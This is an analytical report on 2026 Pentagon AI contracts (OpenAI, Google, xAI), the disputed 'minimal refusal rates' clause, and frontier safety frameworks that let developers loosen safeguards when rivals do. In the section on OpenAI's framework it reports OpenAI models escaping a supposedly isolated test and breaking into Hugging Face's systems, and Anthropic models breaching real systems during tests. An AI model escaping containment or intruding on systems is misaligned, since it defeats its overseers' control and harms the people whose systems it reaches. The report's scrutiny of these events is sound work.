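Anthropic's terms barred a commander from using its AI to let a drone choose and attack its own targets, whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI's bar this only where a law or policy requires human control. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). The main rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the Pentagon decided that launching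 the drone involved enough human judgement, OpenAI's clause would not obviously prevent its use.

The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The extract only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing but not in the words about human control. Other parts of the contract may tie it more clearly to the current rules. Even then, the current directive permits autonomous weapons once they have passed a review.

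### The surveillance amendments of March

The original surveillance clause relied on laws that, as Amodei had complained, were not written with AI in mind. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts as saying that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance.

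On 2 March OpenAI announced two additional clauses. One bans the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the other, the Pentagon accepts that the ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. This restriction goes beyond the law as those experts understand it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to contain "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and that other parts might undermine the guarantee.

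The words "intentional" and "deliberate" may not rule out incidental surveillance. An agency that monitors foreigners could also collect Americans' messages and truthfully say that it was not targeting Americans. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow this. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. That assurance appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the two clauses it published.

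The amendments followed a public backlash. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, according to Nolan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Within days, pressure from customers and staff had tightened a limit on military use, which commercial pressure has rarely done. The limit concerned surveillance, where foreign rivalry gave the Pentagon the weakest reason to resist.

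### Cloud servers, engineers and the right to leave

OpenAI argues it can enforce its red lines better than Anthropic could, because it does not rely on the contract alone. It runs the models on cloud servers and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layers of training and software that block forbidden uses. The stack includes classifiers, programs that scan the model's work for signs of misuse. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also supposed to be "in the loop".

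OpenAI's main argument about weapons is that the contract restricts its models to cloud servers, while a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the weapon itself. A Google DeepMind researcher gave this some support, telling Nolan that current large language models are too big and too slow to run in something like a drone. But the cloud rule would not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to a drone over a network. Preventing that depends on the contract's other terms and the classifiers.

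Classifiers have limits too. They may recognise a request to build a nerve agent from its wording, but they can't always tell whether a search through someone's records is lawful, because that depends on facts that may not appear in the request, such as the person's nationality or whether there is a warrant.

The amended contract that The Intercept obtained describes the engineers' job as helping government staff set up and use the system. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. An engineer whose job is to make the system useful to a commander isn't ideally placed to stop the commander from misusing it. Any power the engineers have to do so may be described in the "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely.

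OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". But it would first have to discover the breach on a classified network. If it did terminate, it would lose the work and might face the same treatment as Anthropic. The Pentagon would still have seven other suppliers, so the threat to leave gave OpenAI less leverage in May than in February.

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is at least arguable for surveillance. Anthropic had a clear ban on weapons but no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI has some technical means, but its ban has a large exception.

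### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Documents released in September 2026 suggest that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for models trained to refuse less.

According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, an expanded version of the July 2025 contract, numbered P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate page, dated 6 February 2026, agreeing to a version with the same number.

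OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon proposed this phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

But the government's account changed several times. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text came from the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon official offered a full explanation and then stopped answering.

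A clerical mistake is quite possible, since a draft and a final contract can carry the same version number. The signed page proves only that OpenAI agreed to some text called P00003. The government promised to release the correct document but gave no date. The contract of 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. So the public knows that OpenAI agreed to supply something called Mission Models, but not how often those models refuse requests or which requests they refuse.

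The phrase is ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". A milder interpretation is that the Pentagon wanted to remove refusals that make no sense for an army. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank enemy fighters for drone strikes, an ordinary planning task for an air force. Scale AI had retrained Llama to remove similar refusals. But a low overall refusal rate would not distinguish between requests to plan an air strike and requests to monitor Americans.

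Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the Pentagon still asked for this, at about the time of Hegseth's January memorandum demanding models free of usage limits. On 28 February, OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to make its models perform better on national security work. It could not easily have said so if it had signed the disputed text three weeks earlier.

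### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, introduced principles that also apply to the company's existing Pentagon work. OpenAI said the restrictions in its contract were consistent with the principles.

The principles cover surveillance in more detail than the contract extracts do. OpenAI will not support domestic uses that infer sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them, retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or fabricate evidence. It also rules out automated decisions that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or detention.

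The principles seem looser on weapons than the February red line. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision about every action. People must decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where, for how long and under what constraints. A commander might approve attacks on enemy tanks in one valley for two hours and leave the system to find and strike each tank. That seems to fit the principles, although OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of the targeting process. It is harder to reconcile with the red line, which was "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

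OpenAI will apply the principles case by case and build up what it calls "case law". It promises to share these precedents within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow. It has made no such promise to outsiders, who will struggle to tell whether OpenAI still interprets a published principle as it did in July. In August OpenAI followed up with *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), an initiative to help public oversight bodies understand how governments use AI.

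OpenAI did not mention a rival state when it narrowed its military ban in January 2024, but by 2026 rivalry had become a large part of its case. In February it cited "growing threats from potential adversaries" as a reason to sign. In July it wrote that the balance of power could shift against democracy if authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies did not. Neither text named China. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives and was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence, was more direct in November. At a conference on US-China military AI competition, she urged caution about what Americans share in AI talks with Beijing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

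### Google, xAI and the agreements of 1 May

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as suppliers for "lawful operational use". SpaceX was on the list because it now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Reflection is a startup that, as Warren noted, had not yet publicly released a model. The department spoke of American leadership and "unprecedented emerging threats" but mentioned no restrictions on use.

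Few details of these agreements are public. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven companies had accepted OpenAI's terms. In Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, one unnamed supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

Most of what outsiders know about Google's deal comes from a person who spoke anonymously to The Information, a technology publication, in late April. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that the full details are classified, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that Google had never confirmed them. But a source separately confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike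 deal*, 2026).

Under the reported contract, both sides agree that Google's AI is "not intended for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, and that the Pentagon should not put it to either use. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the wording, which specifically includes target selection and in that respect covers more than OpenAI's weapons clause. But the wording expresses a shared intention, and experts told Nolan that it does not bind the Pentagon. The contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions.

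Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock interprets this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says it controls its own safeguards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who has criticised talk of an AI race, considered Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

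xAI also accepted "all lawful use", and it has published no limits of its own that would match OpenAI's. The documents about Google and xAI that The Intercept obtained contain no section on oversight like the one in OpenAI's contract. That is weak evidence, because the government had not yet handed over the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

### Google's employees object again

Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and around a thousand had signed by early May. More than 3,000 had signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, and called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces.

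In 2018 Google had a commercial reason to listen to its engineers because it could not easily replace those who left. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the threat of resignation, and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for staff to organise. According to the DeepMind researcher, many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

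The researcher worried most about the precedent. Today's models may be poorly suited to weapons, but if suppliers get used to providing general-purpose AI with few constraints, they will find it hard to tighten the terms for more capable models.

### What Congress could add to the contracts

Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July, asking for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, whether AI systems help select targets, and whether the Pentagon analyses bulk data on Americans. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms that it had withheld from Anthropic.

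Legislation could do more than a letter. A contract that permits every lawful use becomes stricter when the law does, so one statute could restrict all eight suppliers at once, without any of them renegotiating or risking the loss of business to the others. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put AI rules into S. 4784, its version of the 2027 defence authorization bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules would write the principle of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

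The committee would ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not its use in choosing nuclear targets. It largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds the budget of the office that would check the weapons.

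These limits are modest, and the committee's Republican majority took most of them from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Neither party seems to have thought that minimum rules for military AI would help foreign rivals. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more precise rule, that a person should have at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. In a white paper quoted by Axios, the group warned that an operator without time to think could become a rubber stamp.

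The bill may not pass in this form, or at all. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate failed to open debate on S. 4784. In mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact a compromise by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again, probably with Reed as chairman of the Senate committee.

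### Did the other companies undercut Anthropic?

The Pentagon had alternatives before Anthropic refused. Warren's letter cites a report, dated 23 February, of xAI's deal for classified systems. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the next day. Once OpenAI had signed too, Google could say that it was only joining others. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the company said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of suppliers. Google could also argue, as Nolan points out, that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. Other companies could see those risks in how Anthropic had been treated.

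The Pentagon seems to have used this competition deliberately. Warren quotes a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Publicly, the department said it wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one, a sensible aim for any large customer.

OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain designation. A company that only wanted its competitor's contract had little reason to do this, although OpenAI gave up nothing by asking and signed without waiting for an answer. It also obtained a ban on surveillance with purchased data, which addressed part of Amodei's complaint that the law was out of date.

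Oddly, the Pentagon accepted this ban from OpenAI days after punishing Anthropic. ITZine's *OpenAI согласовало использование своих ИИ‑моделей в сети Пентагона* reports that the government says it had offered Anthropic the same terms. The published clauses may have been easier for the Pentagon to accept because they present each limit as something the law or its own policy already requires, so OpenAI does not appear to overrule the military. But OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards would let it block a lawful use in practice, which Hegseth said no supplier could do. Either the secret text limits that discretion, or the Pentagon tolerated from OpenAI what it would not tolerate from Anthropic, in which case it objected to Anthropic itself at least as much as to the restrictions.

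On the public evidence, OpenAI secured a similar limit on surveillance and a weaker one on weapons. Google, if the leaked terms are accurate, secured almost nothing it could enforce, and there is no sign that xAI sought any limits. All these companies faced the same foreign rivals but got different terms, so the foreign threat explains the outcome less well than the Pentagon's ability to switch suppliers easily. Fear of those rivals helps explain why the Pentagon wanted AI on its classified networks so quickly, but OpenAI had been seeking defence work since 2024 and would probably have taken the contract without that fear.

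## Safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

A safety framework restricts the developer itself, unlike the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed with the Pentagon, which restrict the customer. Several developers' frameworks now allow them to take less care if a competitor does.

The change is clearest in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell short, but it now promises to stop only in certain situations, defined by what its competitors are doing.

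### The pause commitment that Anthropic gave up

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, tied that promise to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with only a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached it needed safeguards called ASL-3, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers.

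If Anthropic couldn't put ASL-3 in place at once, the policy set out what it had to do:

1. It could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
2. If those weren't enough, it had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the weak point was security, it had to delete the weights.
3. Until it met the security standard, it couldn't train a model of equal or greater ability.

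Anthropic expected to need the second step rarely.

Anthropic's promise had always had an exception. In 2023 it covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments. By May 2025 the exception was much wider. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if any other frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

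This wider exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic later described the old policy as if the exception hadn't existed, saying the policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did. The 2026 rewrite was less of a reversal than it looked, because Anthropic built the whole policy around an idea that had already been in the footnote. The bigger change had come earlier, when Anthropic widened the exception from hostile states to ordinary competitors.

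### What version 3.0 promises instead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

The first list contains some firm promises. For example, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. But the promise to delay now covers only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Whether Anthropic must delay such a model depends on its competitors.

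| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
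| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's text but follows from what the other rows leave out. The 2013 model of a race predicts the least safety in this situation.

The first two promises also require evidence about other companies' secrets. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. If the evidence is unclear, neither promise applies, so uncertainty favours going ahead. The word "every" makes the second promise even harder to trigger. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of showing strong safeguards, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41 per cent.

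Anthropic doesn't define "a significant lead" in months or test scores, and it judges for itself whether it has one.

Anthropic replaced the old thresholds with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for its safety work, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development inside the company. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes how dangerous Anthropic's models are, what protects against the dangers, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

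A Risk Report could expose the kind of reasoning that the old footnote allowed. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The old footnote required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk but not to publish this comparison. When this reasoning plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Normally the chief executive and one senior safety official decide.

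Anthropic revised the policy four times by July. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the condition about a significant lead and says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its promises don't cover.

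The July version is narrower in one respect. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic added that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. AI could therefore be doing much of the research before the promise to delay applied.

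### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't keep the world safe by pausing its AI development. If it paused while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

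Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the promise because it expected the situation to arise, so no particular rival's advance explains the timing.

Anthropic also doubted its old method. It wrote that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid", because nobody could yet say which tests would show that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. For example, on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

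A higher threshold, for models that dramatically sped up AI research, would have required Anthropic at least to protect its weights from state-level thieves. If it couldn't, it would have had to stop. The old promise was about to become harder to keep, which gave Anthropic a reason to change it even if its competitors had made no progress.

This reasoning does not mention China, and "competitor" could mean an American company as easily as a Chinese one. In the post announcing the new policy, however, Anthropic (2026) complained that policymakers had come to prioritize AI competitiveness and economic growth, while safety had made little progress in Washington. The old policy was based on the assumption that voluntary promises would help bring about binding rules for everyone.

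Foreign rivalry seems to have mattered mainly indirectly, by making regulation less likely. Anthropic's stated reason was competition between companies, which explains the text better than foreign rivalry does. In the same text, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models protect them against attackers backed by "top-tier states", so the risk of a foreign rival stealing weights is a reason for more safeguards.

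*AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gave a less generous explanation, describing the rewrite as part of a trend in which developers weaken their commitments as profit incentives grow. It also pointed out that Anthropic was gaining over a million users a day at the time. Nothing public shows that revenue drove the decision, but the new policy allows the company to stay in the market, so commercial interest is hard to rule out as a motive.

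### Was the change a concession to Hegseth?

Version 3.0 took effect on the day of the meeting with Hegseth, and Axios presented it as coming amid the dispute with the Trump administration. Hegseth had made clear that he preferred speed to caution, so a developer hoping to keep him as a customer had some reason to sound less likely to stop.

The change fits poorly with this explanation. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift limits in its usage policy and its contract. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, and Anthropic states in it that the usage policy deals with other concerns. Loosening the pause commitment gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Two days later, Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand.

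The rewrite also looks like the product of long preparation. It replaced almost the whole document, and such changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic had already set out the central argument in its 2025 footnote. In the same February it gave its staff a matching policy on reporting breaches. It could hardly have prepared all this in response to a meeting held that day, so the timing was probably a coincidence, though months of friction with the government may have made a looser policy more attractive.

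### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had given itself a similar option ten months earlier. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, said the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* linked the clause to growing pressure to release models faster.

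OpenAI set four limits on using it. It would have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risk had really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These limits are tighter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which Anthropic could have used before a rival had finished its model. But OpenAI itself judges the overall risk, and the more danger a rival has already created, the easier it is to conclude that a weaker safeguard adds little risk.

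Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was more general. Google wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations had similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether the rest of the field did. In that passage, Google did not commit to confirming what a rival had done or to staying ahead of it.

In its framework of the same month, Meta made the comparison with rivals part of how it defined danger. It promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as the spread of a new biological weapon, if it couldn't reduce the risk. Meta's model would no longer be unique if another company had already released one that could do the same. A rival's release could therefore move the threshold without any decision by Meta, so Meta didn't need a separate clause for lowering its safeguards.

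### OpenAI's framework after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

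OpenAI began to tighten its safety practice before it had a new framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring would add about 20 per cent in computing overhead. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI still used its existing framework to designate Astra as Critical. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. It was working on a framework to codify this.

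OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November, models had to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use and then public use. OpenAI said these requirements slowed its releases.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards at some sacrifice, although its competitors had become no less of a threat in those months. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached real systems during tests, so a company looking for an excuse to relax could have argued that the whole field was now dangerous. OpenAI's choice suggests that a serious accident, with regulators watching, can outweigh competition for a while, and that a company won't necessarily use a clause that permits it to lower its safeguards.

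### How three developers could lower their safeguards in turn

The danger in these clauses is easier to see when several developers have them. Suppose companies A, B and C each test a new model for 12 weeks before release. B and C have each reserved the right to test for less time if a rival does, as long as they still test longer than that rival.

A wants to launch early and cuts its testing to 8 weeks. B announces that the risk has changed and cuts its own testing to 9 weeks, and C does the same. This shrinks A's head start from four weeks to one, so A has the same reason to cut as before and goes down to 5 weeks. B and C then cut to 6. Neither has broken its promise, but both now test for half as long as they did at the start.

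These clauses let a developer weaken its safeguards only if a rival's are already weaker, so the first developer to proceed with weaker safeguards must have rewritten its framework or never had one. The least careful developer therefore influences what the others allow themselves. If that developer is Chinese, rivalry between states can affect an American company's framework in this way, though an American developer would have the same effect.

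The slide can also start with a mistaken belief about a rival. Suppose A still tests for 12 weeks but keeps its methods secret, and B wrongly concludes that A has cut its testing to 8 weeks. B cuts its own to 9, and C, which can see what B has done, may go below 12 as well. OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts rigorously is meant to prevent this, but its effectiveness depends on how much OpenAI can find out about what other companies are doing.

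A company that loosens its safeguards after a rival does can say that it adds little to the total risk, but whether this is true depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will provide them, so a second such model adds relatively little risk. But suppose the danger is a system escaping its developer's control, and weaker testing gives each company's system an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total chance is then just under 4 per cent with two companies and almost 6 per cent with three. The third company adds nearly as much risk as the first, so the other two companies' weaker testing doesn't excuse its own.

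A fixed minimum would stop the decline in testing time. If B and C promised never to test for less than 10 weeks, they would not go below that whatever A did. Anthropic's promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections is a minimum of this kind. But B and C could rewrite a minimum they set themselves, as Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. A legal minimum of 10 weeks would also apply to A, which would remove the advantage that started the decline.

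A trustworthy public finding would also stop B and C from reacting to a false rumour, and it would let customers and regulators see what A had done. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their access can include unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

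In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what it can conclude. These terms should make it difficult to hide a serious failure completely. But even a candid report would only inform the other developers, and if it confirmed that OpenAI had lowered a safeguard, it could give them grounds to do the same.

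The promise to remain safer than the worst rival doesn't stop developers from loosening their safety commitments, because B and C kept that promise throughout as they loosened theirs. Requiring developers to announce and explain each change doesn't stop them either, unless someone is prepared to act on the explanation.

### Would it help if one company stopped?

Anthropic defends its conditional promise by arguing that if a careful company stops and its customers and researchers move to a careless one, the public faces the same models with fewer safeguards. A company at the frontier can also show that a safeguard is affordable, and others may copy it, as has happened before. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

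Anthropic's policy contained the strict promise when lawmakers built on it. Companies that follow Anthropic's example may also loosen their commitments when it does. The Center for AI Safety describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development creates pressure to loosen them further.

Critics also object that Anthropic's promise to pause lapses when a rival is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest and the public most needs the promise. A company with a comfortable lead can take its time without having promised anything, so a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company.

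Anthropic can reply that the old promise would have failed at the same moment, since the board could rewrite it at any time and eventually did. A company that states in advance when it will and won't stop is at least more honest than one that promises to stop, then changes its mind. If careful competitors believe a promise to match them, it can also encourage them to stay careful, as in the trust dilemma.

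That argument works best if the condition is easy to meet and to check, but Anthropic's condition is hard to meet and hard to check. A promise to match any one competitor that submitted to an independent audit, for example, would be easier to trigger than one that requires strong evidence about all competitors, though it would also be a greater burden on Anthropic.

OpenAI has similarly concluded that others need to join in. After pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026, it argued for common standards under which careful developers would not fall behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It acknowledged that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the pause shows that a company can stop for a time without a rival's agreement and remain in business, so developers that refuse to promise any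 unilateral delay need a better justification than that delay is impossible.

### The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tegmark chairs, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on published policies, research and company disclosures, and on a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios reported the results in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

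| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, ranked first |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | Ranked fourth, up from sixth |
| xAI | Failing grade, ranked seventh, down from fourth |
| DeepSeek | Failing grade |
| Mistral | Failing grade |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The industry as a whole was weakest in the category of existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks.

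The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement and on what companies disclose. The institute has long campaigned for strong measures against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. A company that publishes little and ignores the survey tends to score badly even if its private practice is good. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not respond to the survey. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, complained that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

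The finding about pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare the old texts with the new ones. In Anthropic's case, the comparison supports the finding. The index contains little about why the companies retreated. All four that did are American and face the same Chinese competitors, but they also compete with one another and answer to the same government. The companies with failing grades are from the United States, China and France, so there are poor marks on both sides of the rivalry.

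### What the law adds, and what it leaves to the armed forces

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

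The act makes it harder to ignore a published promise, but it sets no minimum level of safety. In the three-developer example, B and C could each legally publish a shorter testing period with a justification. A company can also limit what the law makes binding. Anthropic states that it addresses SB 53's definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily be a breach of the act.

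New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a legal minimum. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of their own frameworks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. An official code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They still make the first assessment, but a regulator can dispute it. The act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so it can bind American and Chinese companies.

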